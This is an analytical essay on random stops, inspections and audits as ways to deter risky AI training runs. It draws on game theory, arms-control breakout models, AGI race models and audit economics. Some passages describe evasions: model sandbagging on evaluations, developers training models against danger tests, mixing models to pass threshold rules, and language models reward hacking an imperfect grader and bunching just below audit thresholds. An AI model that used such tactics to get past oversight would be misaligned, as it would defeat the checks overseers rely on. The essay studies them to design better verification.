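The verifier in the earlier example loses 1 for each visit and values catching a violation at 20. Suppose it loses 30 from a missed violation and 10 from a caught one, since even a caught violation has done some harm. The developer has G = 10 and K = 40, and a visit always catches a cheat. Without commitment, the verifier visits 20% of the time and the developer cheats 5% of the time. The verifier loses 1.5 on average, whether it visits (1 + 0.05 × 10) or does not (0.05 × 30).

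Now suppose the verifier announces that it will visit slightly more than 20% of the time, and lets a random device decide each visit so that the verifier can't change its mind. The developer expects to lose by cheating, so it complies. The verifier makes practically the same number of visits as before, but its average loss falls from 1.5 to about 0.2, all of it from the visits.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves a version of this result for a longer contest. An inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over more periods, and the other side can count the visits as they happen. The inspector commits to the odds of a visit in each period and uses a "roulette wheel" with verifiable probabilities to decide whether to make one. The best odds are the same as without commitment, but the other side now acts legally for as long as any visits remain. The odds also don't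 depend on how many violations the inspector has missed, which is useful because the inspector wouldn't know that number.

Unlike the dates, the odds should be public, because a developer that knows the odds can work out that cheating doesn't pay.

The gain from commitment depends on what the inspector wants. Von Stengel assumes that the inspector would rather see no violation than catch one, because a caught violation means that inspections failed to deter it. In the simplest game in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' paper, by contrast, the inspector gains 1 by catching a cheat, loses 1 when a visit finds nothing, and loses 2 when a cheat escapes. The developer gains 2 from successful cheating and loses 1 if caught.

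Visiting at a rate above two thirds would deter that developer but cost the inspector about 0.67 on average. If the inspector announced a rate just below two thirds, the developer would cheat. The inspector's earnings when it caught the developer would almost exactly cover its losses when it didn't, so it would prefer that the developer cheat. A verifier that keeps the fines it collects could have the same motive, so the fines for a forbidden training run should go to somebody else.

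#### What happens when the visits run out

Von Stengel's result holds only while visits remain. After the last one, the other side cheats in every remaining period where it gains from cheating. In a contest with three weeks, one visit, one planned violation, and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector does best to visit with probability 1/4 in the first week, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. A developer that waits for the visit before cheating therefore has a 50% chance of cheating undetected.

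The imaginary agreement is flawed because a developer that knows the verifier draws only three secret dates can count the visits. If all dates in the twelve weeks are equally likely, nearly three weeks of the run remain on average after the last visit, and the developer can spend them on forbidden hacking tasks without risking another visit.

The verifier can close the gap by making a separate random draw each day, with a 3 in 84 chance of a visit, which averages three visits over 84 days. A visit yesterday then doesn't change the chance of a visit today. Von Stengel suggests a similar extension, in which a treaty fixes the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number and uses a public source of randomness. The verifier's costs become less predictable, since some runs would get six visits and others none.

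### How quickly a cheat could break out

Catching a cheat helps only if it happens before the cheat gets what it wanted. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a country would need to get a bomb after abandoning its restraint. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more, so that other governments could react. For AI, breakout time is the time a developer or country would need to reach a dangerous or decisive capability after secretly resuming forbidden work.

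The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes breakout time in a model of a pause between two rival countries. The leader starts six months ahead. Both countries stop work on more capable AI but continue safety research, and both pay for monitoring. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader remains paused, it needs about 12 months to catch up. It needs more than six months because much of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

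Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of no discovery in a window of w months is e^(−mw), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−mw).

In Gan's worked example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 3.2 from a breakout that its rival doesn't discover in time, and 1.0 from an open race. A successful breakout therefore gains 0.7 over compliance. A discovered one loses 1.5, because the rival restarts and the race resumes. Under the basic condition, the minimum chance of discovery needed to deter a breakout is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. With a 12-month window, that requires a discovery rate of about 0.032 a month, or one every 31 months.

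#### The two limits on monitoring

There must be enough monitoring to deter cheating, but countries will pay for only so much. Each country pays 27 times m, the monthly rate of discovery. The pause is worth 1.5 more to it than an open race, so it will refuse to pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to reach the required 32% chance of discovery. If a cheat can catch up faster than that, deterring it costs more than the pause is worth.

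The window starts at 12 months but shrinks even if both countries keep their promises. The number of chips in each country keeps doubling, every six months in the example, so a country that breaks out later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause, 6.89 months at month 18.9, and 5.7 months after two years. After month 18.9, the two countries would no longer both agree to pay for enough monitoring. A constant visible lead is therefore a poor guide to how safe the leader is.

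The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | When both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | Up to month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Up to month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | Up to month 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | Up to month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |
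| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Up to month 25.5 |

Gan describes all these inputs as illustrative and has no evidence for the values that the two countries put on survival and control, so the dates aren't forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in every variation Gan tries that has a window to begin with. Weekly draws would deter less for the same reason, as more chips shortened the runs.

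#### Deterring a breakout without preventing it

Even at the threshold, where the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that breaks out anyway succeeds 68% of the time. That chance of discovery is enough to make breaking out unattractive only to a government that weighs the risks as the model assumes. It will not stop a government that is reckless or expects to be harder to catch.

To cut the success rate to 10%, the monitors would have to make ln(10)/12, or 0.19, discoveries a month, six times as many as deterrence requires. Neither country would pay for that. At the highest rate they would pay for, 0.056 a month, a breakout at the start of the pause would still have a 51% chance of success. A random stop has the same limitation. A stop probability of 0.2 may be enough to deter a developer, but a developer that starts the run anyway will finish it four times out of five.

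The threat in Gan's model is also hard to carry out. After discovering a breakout, the injured country must prefer an open race to waiting, even though a race raises the chance of a catastrophe for both. In the main example, that chance is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do, and restarting is just worthwhile. Gan's simulations of the same scenario put the chance at 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for an immediate race. With those figures, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the threat doesn't deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and both countries would support the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

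Greater danger weakens the agreement between Gan's two countries because the only punishment they can threaten, racing, is itself dangerous. Halting the offender's run would reduce the danger, so an enforcer would have less reason to hold back. But someone must have the power to impose the halt, and neither country does.

### Races in which danger does not deter

In the basic condition, G depends on what happens if the developer stays out. In the analysis so far, staying out earns nothing. In a race, it may mean that a rival wins, and then the developer may start a run that it expects to end badly.

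#### A disaster that everyone shares

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first country gets a prize V while the second gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country D. The payoffs are

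first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected harm from the disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a disaster would cost each country 100. Going first beats going second once the prize is worth more than 20, but deploying is worth the risk only if the prize is above (10 + 50)/0.5, or 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each country deploys although it expects to lose by it. A larger disaster widens this region without changing anyone's decision. If the disaster would cost 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020.

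The stop probability needed is higher if each country thinks it is the safer one. Each then expects an extra gain from going first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. RogerDearnaley's illustrative company put those chances at 80% for itself and 60% for somebody else. With D at 100, this adds 20 to the value of going first, and the addition grows with the danger. In a run with G = 10 and K = 40, it would raise the stop probability needed from 0.2 to 30/70, or 0.43.

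The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a country's waiting changes neither whether its rival deploys nor how dangerous the rival's system is. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the danger would no longer cancel out. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found restraint can be stable if the countries choose before the race begins and the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's own model starts with the race already under way.

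A penalty that falls on one country alone doesn't cancel out. If the first country also had to pay 50 when its system proved unsafe, it would wait until the prize reached 70 instead of 20. Only a penalty of twice D, 200 here, would make it wait as long as the two countries' combined interests require. No one could pay that for a global disaster, but smaller penalties still help. This supports the case for random stops, because a developer halted by the draw also loses something its rival keeps.

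That private loss then has to grow with the stakes of the race. Suppose a finished run would earn the developer 10 and also spare it a loss of 50 from being beaten. G is now 60, and if K stays at 40, the stop probability has to rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Sharing the prize helps by lowering G. Tan finds that nobody would have a reason to rush if the second country were certain to get half.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the industry towards speed and raises the risk. Commitment devices help in some of the settings the paper studies, but not all.

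#### Stops that rivals see too late

*Racing to Ruin* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, 2026) presents a model in which danger does restrain companies. Two companies advance their technology, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that destroys both. Either can stop for good and keep the profits from what it has built, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each can see at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A company at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

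The result changes when news of a stop travels slowly. A company that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the disaster can still happen in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, both companies can keep racing until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping first. If news travels fast enough, both always stop eventually, though each waits a little, hoping the other will stop first.

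The delay may have to be very long to do this much harm. In one example, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if the companies keep racing, and perpetual racing can sustain itself only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Distrust does more damage, as when each company in the same example believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop.

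- If news takes more than about 2.3 units, stopping together is one possible outcome and racing to disaster is another.
- If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, both companies always race until disaster strikes.
- If it arrives faster than that, it becomes worthwhile to stop first.

The middle result arises because quicker news makes it cheaper to keep racing while waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

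Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If a public draw halted every company at the same moment, none would have to go first. Each would still need quick and trustworthy proof that the others had stopped.

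*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, so a pause needn't be permanent. When the companies are level, both pause if their technology is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, and both race if it is. If this is right, restraint is easiest to arrange before companies get far ahead of their safeguards, and a scheme introduced later would need a much higher chance of a stop.

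These models assume a given prize for winning, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute its size for countries. They argue that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well. That would make the true G smaller than racing governments believe. But leaders act on the G they believe in, so a draw has to deter them at that value. Convincing them that the prize is smaller would lower the stop probability needed, as a larger fine would.

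## How to deter risky runs without stopping harmless ones

If every run faces the same draw, a stop probability high enough to deter risky runs deters harmless ones too. In the earlier example with G = 10 and K = 5, a stop probability above 0.67 deters the developer whether or not its run is dangerous. Developers with more to gain will start anyway and lose two runs in three, including harmless ones. A draw can treat the two kinds of run differently only if the stop probability depends on a feature that is more common in risky runs.

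### Stopping only flagged runs

Suppose the verifier tests every run and enters only the flagged ones in the draw. The test flags a share r of risky runs and a share f of harmless ones, and the draw halts a flagged run with probability q. A risky run then faces a stop probability of rq, and a harmless run faces fq. Since a developer stays out when its stop probability is above G / (G + K), the scheme deters a risky run when

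rq > G / (G + K)

and lets a harmless run of the same value go ahead when

fq < G / (G + K).

Because q can't be more than 1, no random draw can deter a risky run if r is below G / (G + K). With G = 10 and K = 5, r must be at least 2/3, so a test that flags only half of risky runs can't deter them, even if the verifier halts every flagged run. That test could deter them only if K, the loss from a halt, rose above 10.

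Suppose the test flags 90% of risky runs and 5% of harmless ones. With G = 10 and K = 5, q must be above 0.667/0.9, or about 0.74, and at that value the draw halts 3.7% of harmless runs. If K, the loss from a halt, is 40 instead, q must be above only 0.22, and the draw halts 1.1% of harmless runs.

The heavier penalty doesn't reduce the expected loss to harmless developers. That loss is fq(G + K), which at the lowest q that deters equals (f/r)G, whatever the penalty. In both examples it is 0.56, or 5.6% of the gain from the run. The heavier penalty does reduce waste, though. Suppose halting a run always destroys 15 (the gain of 10 and 5 of computing) and the rest of the penalty is a fine. Among 1,000 harmless runs, the lighter penalty destroys about 556. The heavier one destroys about 167 and transfers another 389 in fines from developers that did nothing wrong to whoever collects them.

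A verifier could also randomly halt some unflagged runs, as in the earlier scheme where a flag raises the weekly chance of a halt from 1% to 10%. But this adds little deterrence for the number of harmless runs it stops. Raising the stop probability for flagged runs by one percentage point adds 0.9 points for risky runs and 0.05 for harmless ones. The same increase for unflagged runs adds 0.1 points for risky runs and 0.95 for harmless ones. So the verifier should halt unflagged runs only if halting every flagged run isn't enough to deter risky ones. With a test that flags half of risky runs, and G = 10 and K = 5, it would have to halt every flagged run and a third of unflagged ones, which would stop 37% of harmless runs.

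The verifier usually won't know what each run is worth, so it has to choose one q for all of them. The table shows the effect of each choice when the developer loses 40 from a halt.

| Chance of a halt after a flag (q) | Deters risky runs with gains up to | Harmless runs halted | Harmless runs go ahead if they gain more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 33 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
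| 0.75 | 83 | 3.8% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 360 | 5% | 2.1 |

To deter runs worth up to 360, a verifier that halted all runs with the same probability would have to stop 90% of harmless ones. Halting every run that this test flags deters the same runs but stops only 5% of harmless ones. If the most valuable runs are also the most dangerous, the verifier has a good reason to choose a high q (the chance of halting a flagged run), perhaps even 1. A q of 1 makes the scheme a fixed rule. A lower q makes more sense when the gains are modest or the false alarm rate is high.

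Halting flagged runs can also prevent harm without deterring anyone. A developer that discovers a danger near the end of its run, and faces no fine, abandons the run only if the probability of being stopped is above 0.93. A test with a 90% detection rate can't deter that developer, but halting every run it flags would still stop nine in ten of those dangerous runs.

### What share of stopped runs would be harmless

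Suppose 20 of every 1,000 runs are risky. The test flags 18 of the risky runs and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 73% of the flagged runs are harmless. The draw halts the same fraction, q, of each flagged group, so 73% of the stopped runs are harmless too, whatever q is. Lowering q from 0.74 to 0.22 only reduces the total number of stops, from about 50 to about 15.

When one run in 50 is risky and the false alarm rate is 5%, 73% of stopped runs are harmless. That share falls to 33% if one run in ten is risky, or to 35% if the false alarm rate is cut to 1% instead.

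These figures assume that developers start risky runs anyway. If the scheme works and nobody starts a run they know to be risky, nearly all the stopped runs will be harmless. The scheme would then seem to the public to stop only the wrong runs, and its opponents could call every halt a mistake. Its benefit is the risky runs that developers never started, which are hard to count.

The condition also assumes that developers know whether their runs are risky. A developer that knows only that one run in 50 is risky expects a 6.7% chance of a flag (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05). Even if a flag meant a certain halt, the loss would have to be about 14 times the gain to deter that developer. The scheme can deter developers from taking risks they know about, but the test itself has to catch dangers that nobody suspects.

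### How reliable danger tests are

Nobody seems to have measured r or f for a test of dangerous capabilities. Measuring them would require a set of models known to be dangerous and another known to be safe, but people can't yet tell dangerous models from safe ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current assessments of models' capabilities and behaviour as unreliable. Models can use shortcuts to find the right answers to multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores and can raise the false alarm rate. Models can also do worse in tests than elsewhere, which lowers the detection rate. Researchers have seen this pattern, called sandbagging, in experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case, so low detection may be a bigger problem than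 false alarms.

It also notes that some developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have warned that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or hacking abilities. If "cannot rule out" counts as a flag and every leading model gets one, then r and f are both 1, and the draw again gives them all the same chance of being picked.

Whether a flag looks like a false alarm can depend on the choice of test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with leading AI models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The researchers had picked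 the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, so a flag based on those scores would look like a false alarm when judged by this trial.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to support firm conclusions. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since.

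In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, novices worked on a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On one virology test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. A verifier using computer-based tests would flag models that one using the laboratory trial would pass. Laboratory trials are closer to the real danger, but an eight-week trial would take up two thirds of the imaginary twelve-week run.

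A test may not have a single detection rate, either. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger they look for. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds in showing the danger. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a danger threshold is

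1 − e^(−kx),

where x is how far past the threshold it has gone. At the threshold itself the chance is zero. Taking k = 1, the detection rate reaches the 0.67 needed with G = 10 and K = 5 only when the model is 1.1 units past the threshold. It reaches the 0.2 needed with K = 40 after 0.22 units, so a heavier penalty would start to deter at a much earlier stage.

Bova and colleagues point out that these quantities are usually hard to estimate for real tests, and that competition between developers can lead to too little testing. Their model also assumes that tests never give false alarms, which the biology studies give some reason to doubt.

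Outside evaluators can miss fewer dangers when they have more access to a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. They describe three levels of access, from sending questions to the model with minimal background information to examining its internals with comprehensive information. More access also makes it harder to keep the model secure and puts more strain on the evaluators' capacity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

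### Developers that adapt to the test

A developer can also deliberately lower the detection rate by training a risky model against the test. Suppose this cuts the rate from 90% to 50%. With K = 40 and q = 0.22, the stop probability falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and the risky run becomes worthwhile for the developer again. To restore deterrence, the verifier has to raise q to 0.4, which increases the share of harmless runs halted from 1.1% to 2%.

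A developer who can retake the test and submit the best result can also avoid detection, because a risky run is then flagged only if it fails every attempt. If each attempt has a 0.9 chance of detecting the run and the errors are independent, the detection rate after four attempts is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. That is just below the 0.67 needed with K = 5, so no draw can deter the run any more.

The verifier could require a test every week and flag any run that fails one. Over twelve weeks, the detection rate would be nearly 100%, but the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm would rise to 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Even with K = 40, the draw would then halt 9% of harmless runs. Both rates would probably be lower in practice, because these figures treat each week's errors as independent, and a test that misjudges a model once is likely to do so again.

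#### Mixing models to get past a rule

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can make every rule-breaking company leave the market voluntarily while every compliant one stays. In their model, a company pays an entry fee C, submits evidence about its AI system, and can then earn up to R, depending on the evidence. In the simplest version, it earns R if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. Rule-breakers stay away if their chance of passing is at most C/R, and compliant companies enter if their chance is above C/R.

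This is the separation condition in different notation. A company loses the fee C if it fails, so K = C, and gains its earnings R minus the fee if it passes, so G = R − C. A pass rate of C/R therefore corresponds to a stop probability of G / (G + K). With a fee of 5 and earnings of 15, risky runs must pass at most a third of the time and harmless runs more than a third of the time.

The main result is that a scheme can deter risky runs without stopping harmless ones only if any random mixture of forbidden systems is also forbidden. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions a credal set if it has this property and includes its boundary. Suppose a rule bans any system that gives dangerous help in more than 10% of hacking requests or more than 10% of biology requests. A company has one model that gives dangerous help in 18% of hacking requests and no biology requests, and another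 that does so in 18% of biology requests and no hacking requests. Each model breaks the rule. If the company sends each request to one of them with equal probability, the combined system gives dangerous help in 9% of each kind of request and passes.

Companies' safety policies are usually checklists of separate thresholds, which tend to have this gap. The regulator can close it by also banning the mixtures, which in this example means limiting the sum of the two rates to 10%. A system with 6% on each test would then fail, although it met the original rule. Singh and colleagues conclude that some rules can't keep out every rule-breaker without also excluding some compliant companies.

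In a simulation, a regulator banned three patterns of results, and a company could mix the three at random. The regulator gave the company a licence when it checked each banned pattern separately, but not when it also banned the mixtures. The other experiments used image classification and simulated data on fairness, not dangerous abilities. The paper's model also assumes that each company's payoff is independent of what others do, which leaves out the races that can make a developer accept a bad gamble.

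### Giving developers a safer alternative

So far the only alternative to a risky run has been no run, but a developer could often carry out a safer version of the same run, such as one that keeps hacking tasks inside a sealed environment. Research on verifying outsourced training deals with a similar choice.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider a company that pays an outside provider to train a model, where the provider could cut corners or plant hidden behaviour in it. After the provider has committed to a record of the training, a random draw picks stretches of the training for a committee to repeat, to see whether the results match. If the committee rejects the work, the provider loses its payment and some or all of a deposit. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the committee will occasionally reject honest work.

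Honesty can be more profitable than cheating only if the chance of catching a cheat is higher than the chance of rejecting honest work. The smaller the gap, the larger the deposit must be. Suppose the payment is 10, cheating saves 4 in costs and brings a hidden benefit of 20 if it succeeds, and the committee rejects honest work 0.5% of the time. If the draw catches 90% of cheats, losing the payment is enough of a deterrent without a deposit. If it catches 30%, the provider must risk losing a deposit of about 51, and if it catches 5%, about 501.

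Su and colleagues measured false rejection rates below 0.5% under fixed settings and at most 1.1% when the committee reused its tolerance for rounding errors on a different dataset. Their method also caught all the attacks they tried. They could measure these rates because a provider either followed the stated recipe or didn't. But a developer can follow a dangerous recipe exactly, so these rates aren't the r and f of a danger test.

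The same comparison applies to a developer choosing between a safe version of a run, worth G, and a risky version, worth an extra E. The safe version is the better choice when

(r − f) q (G + K) > (1 − rq) E.

For example, a safe version of a run might be worth 10 to the developer and a risky version 15, with a loss of 5 if the run is halted. If the test flags 90% of risky runs and 5% of harmless ones, a q of 0.29 is enough to make the developer choose the safe version, and the draw would halt 1.4% of harmless runs. If no safe version existed, deterring the risky run would take a q of 0.83, and the draw would halt 4.2% of harmless runs.

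False alarms now weaken deterrence directly, because they make the safe version of a run less attractive. If the test flagged half of all safe runs, q would have to rise from 0.29 to 0.48. Still, the example suggests that steering developers towards a safer run takes much less than making them give up the run, so random stops would work better alongside clear rules on what makes a run safe.

### When economists recommend random audits

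Flagged runs can be halted at random instead of every time because the threat of a halt may be enough to deter risky ones. Economists reached a similar conclusion about audits. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a borrower who alone knows how well a project did and an investor who can find out only by paying for an audit. The best non-random rule is to audit whenever the borrower reports a result below some level. This resembles an ordinary bond, on which the borrower either pays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and opens the books.

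Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than the fixed rule. Suppose the borrower owes 60 in a good year, when the project returns 100, and 30 in a bad year, when it returns 50. After a good year, an honest borrower keeps 40, while one who falsely reports a bad year keeps 70 if there is no audit. If an audit exposes the lie and the borrower then loses everything, lying pays less on average than honesty once the chance of an audit is above 43%. The investor can skip more than half of the audits that the fixed rule requires and still get honest reports.

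In that outcome nobody lies, so every audit examines an honest borrower, much as a random stop that deters perfectly halts only harmless runs. But an audit reveals the truth and costs an honest borrower only its price, whereas halting a run destroys much of the run's value. Townsend's result therefore directly supports random checks. It supports random stops only in the sense that a threat can deter without being certain to be carried out, and the verifier should halt as few runs as it can.

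In theory, this saving can go to absurd lengths. Townsend notes that if borrowers' dread of total ruin has no limit, the chance of an audit can be almost zero. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), which studies contracts that pay for work and let the payer inspect it, describes a related problem. If the payer can always inspect a little less often and scale up the payments to match, there may be no best contract. A company's worth limits how far a verifier can cut inspections by raising the stakes.

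Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that under very general conditions a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward audited taxpayers who prove truthful. For random stops, this suggests refunding the fine if a later investigation shows that the halted run was harmless. When K is 40 and includes a fine of 35, a refund cuts a harmless developer's expected loss from 0.56 to 0.17, while risky developers still face the full 40.

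The refund requires someone to judge whether the run was dangerous, a judgement the draw was meant to avoid. It should be easier to make after the halt, because investigators can study the saved model without a deadline. Mistakes would also matter less. If investigators wrongly refunded 30% of risky developers, the average loss from a halt would fall from 40 to 29.5, and q would have to rise from 0.22 to 0.28.

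All of this depends on the verifier keeping to the odds it announced. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, observes that the best random audits are hard to enforce because monitoring whether the auditor sticks to them is extremely difficult. One remedy, according to the literature survey in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, is to hand the monitoring to a separately paid supervisor, though the supervisor and the developer could then collude.

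Verifiers may also have too few inspectors to follow up every flag. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study how someone should divide a resource among claimants who each want as much as possible, when they can audit only some of the claimants. The best scheme includes random audits targeted using a cutoff on what claimants report. A verifier that hands out computing allowances to developers would face much the same problem.

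### Random and targeted audits in an experiment

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) compared random and targeted audits in an experiment on language models instead of companies. It trained small models by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring their answers. The grader was imperfect, so the models learned to raise their scores without giving better answers. An audit replaced the grader's score with a more reliable one and imposed a fine if the grader had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance.

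In the random audits, the researchers kept the chance of an audit multiplied by the size of the fine at 1, so the simple theory predicts equal deterrence. The targeted audits checked an answer whenever two graders' disagreement about it exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set so that audits would cover 5% of the starting model's answers. After training, two AI judges compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

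| Type of audit | Answers audited | Fine | How often judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Reliable score for every answer | 100% | none | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits work better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit added 3.9 points to the win rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise, because a few answers with huge fines dominated the learning signal when audits were rare.

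Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial audit, but they checked more answers than planned. As training went on, the two graders disagreed more often, and the share of answers audited rose from 5% to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, random audits added 0.28 points to the win rate and targeted audits added 0.26, so the two were about equally efficient.

The case for stopping only flagged runs still stands. In the experiment, a random audit of a good answer does little harm, because the reliable score is also good and there is no fine. A random stop destroys a harmless run, so targeting matters much more when the random event is the punishment itself. The experiment didn't test that case.

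The result on frequent mild audits applies even less to companies, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and learned from fines on thousands of answers. A company, by contrast, can read the odds in an agreement and work out whether to comply, and it may carry out only a few large runs a year. Still, if its managers judge the risk of being stopped partly from experience, rare halts that have never happened to them may deter them less than the formula predicts.

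The models may also have learned to avoid the targeted audits. Under those audits, 3.7% more answers fell just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. This evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. But developers would have the same incentive to stay below a threshold. If a score of 60 on a danger test raised the chance of a halt from 0 to 0.22, a developer whose model scored 61 could avoid a possible halt by training the model down to 59.

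The verifier could make this less rewarding by raising q gradually with the score, for example from 0 at a score of 40 to 0.44 at a score of 80. Lowering a score from 61 to 59 would then reduce the chance of a halt by only about two percentage points. But some harmless runs with middling scores would face a small chance of being halted, when a single threshold would have kept them out of the draw.

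## The argument for a stop lottery from quantum branching

Another argument for random stops, unrelated to deterrence, rests on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which began with the physicist Hugh Everett. Suppose a particle of light reaches a half-silvered mirror, which may reflect it or let it through. In the textbook account, chance picks one outcome. In the many-worlds account, both happen, each in its own branch of the universe, and people in one branch can't contact people in the other. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability that the textbook account gives its outcome. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that supporters think many-worlds is the simpler theory, despite its countless universes, because it makes fewer assumptions.

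A developer could let a quantum measurement decide whether a dangerous run goes ahead. If many-worlds is true, the run would stop in some branches, and the people there would survive even if the run killed everyone in the others. This argument supports random stops but not random checks.

### Splitting the timeline

The general idea appears in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a 2022 post on Nuño Sempere's blog, Measure is unceasing. Suppose humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction. If the danger is the same in every branch, either they all survive or none does. If a quantum measurement instead picks between two courses of action whose dangers are independent, the chance that both branches die out is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so there is a 75% chance that at least one survives. The average share of the total weight that survives is still 50%, and, as Sempere points out, nobody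 inside either branch is any safer.

The choice has to be large enough to change humanity's prospects. Choosing a house's paint colour by quantum measurement would split the timeline without changing anyone's chance of survival. Sempere's examples include whether the funder Open Philanthropy should invest in OpenAI. He thought shutting OpenAI down, the closest the post comes to a stop lottery, might be a big enough change but didn't look achievable.

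*Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup*, a LessWrong post, applies the idea to training itself. Training involves many random choices, such as which parts of the network to switch off briefly so that the model doesn't rely on them too heavily. Computers usually calculate these choices from a starting number called a seed. If the seed came from a quantum device, each branch would train a slightly different model, and some might turn out well aligned when others didn't. The author gives many-worlds only a 5% chance of being true but thinks the step is cheap enough to be worth taking.

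A new seed may not change anything important. If the danger comes from the training method, every seed could lead to a dangerous model. Stopping the run in some branches makes the branches differ much more than changing the seed does.

### What a 1% draw would do

Suppose a run would kill everyone with probability 0.999 if it finished, and a quantum draw stops it with probability 0.01. Without the draw, people survive in 0.1% of the total weight. With it, they survive in

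0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099,

or about 1.1%. The draw stopped the run in 0.01/0.01099, or 91%, of the surviving outcomes. If the run was harmless all along, the draw costs the developer a 1% chance of losing it.

A draw this rare is useless as a deterrent, since the developer's loss from a halt would have to be more than 99 times its gain. The branching argument also makes different demands on the design:

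- The draw has to be a quantum one. If a computer calculated the result from a fixed seed, every branch would get the same answer. There would be a 1% chance that all of them stopped, instead of a certainty that 1% did.
- One draw should cover every developer. If five companies were each about to start such a run and held separate 1% draws, all five would stop in only one ten-billionth of the weight. A single draw that halts all five keeps the full 1%.
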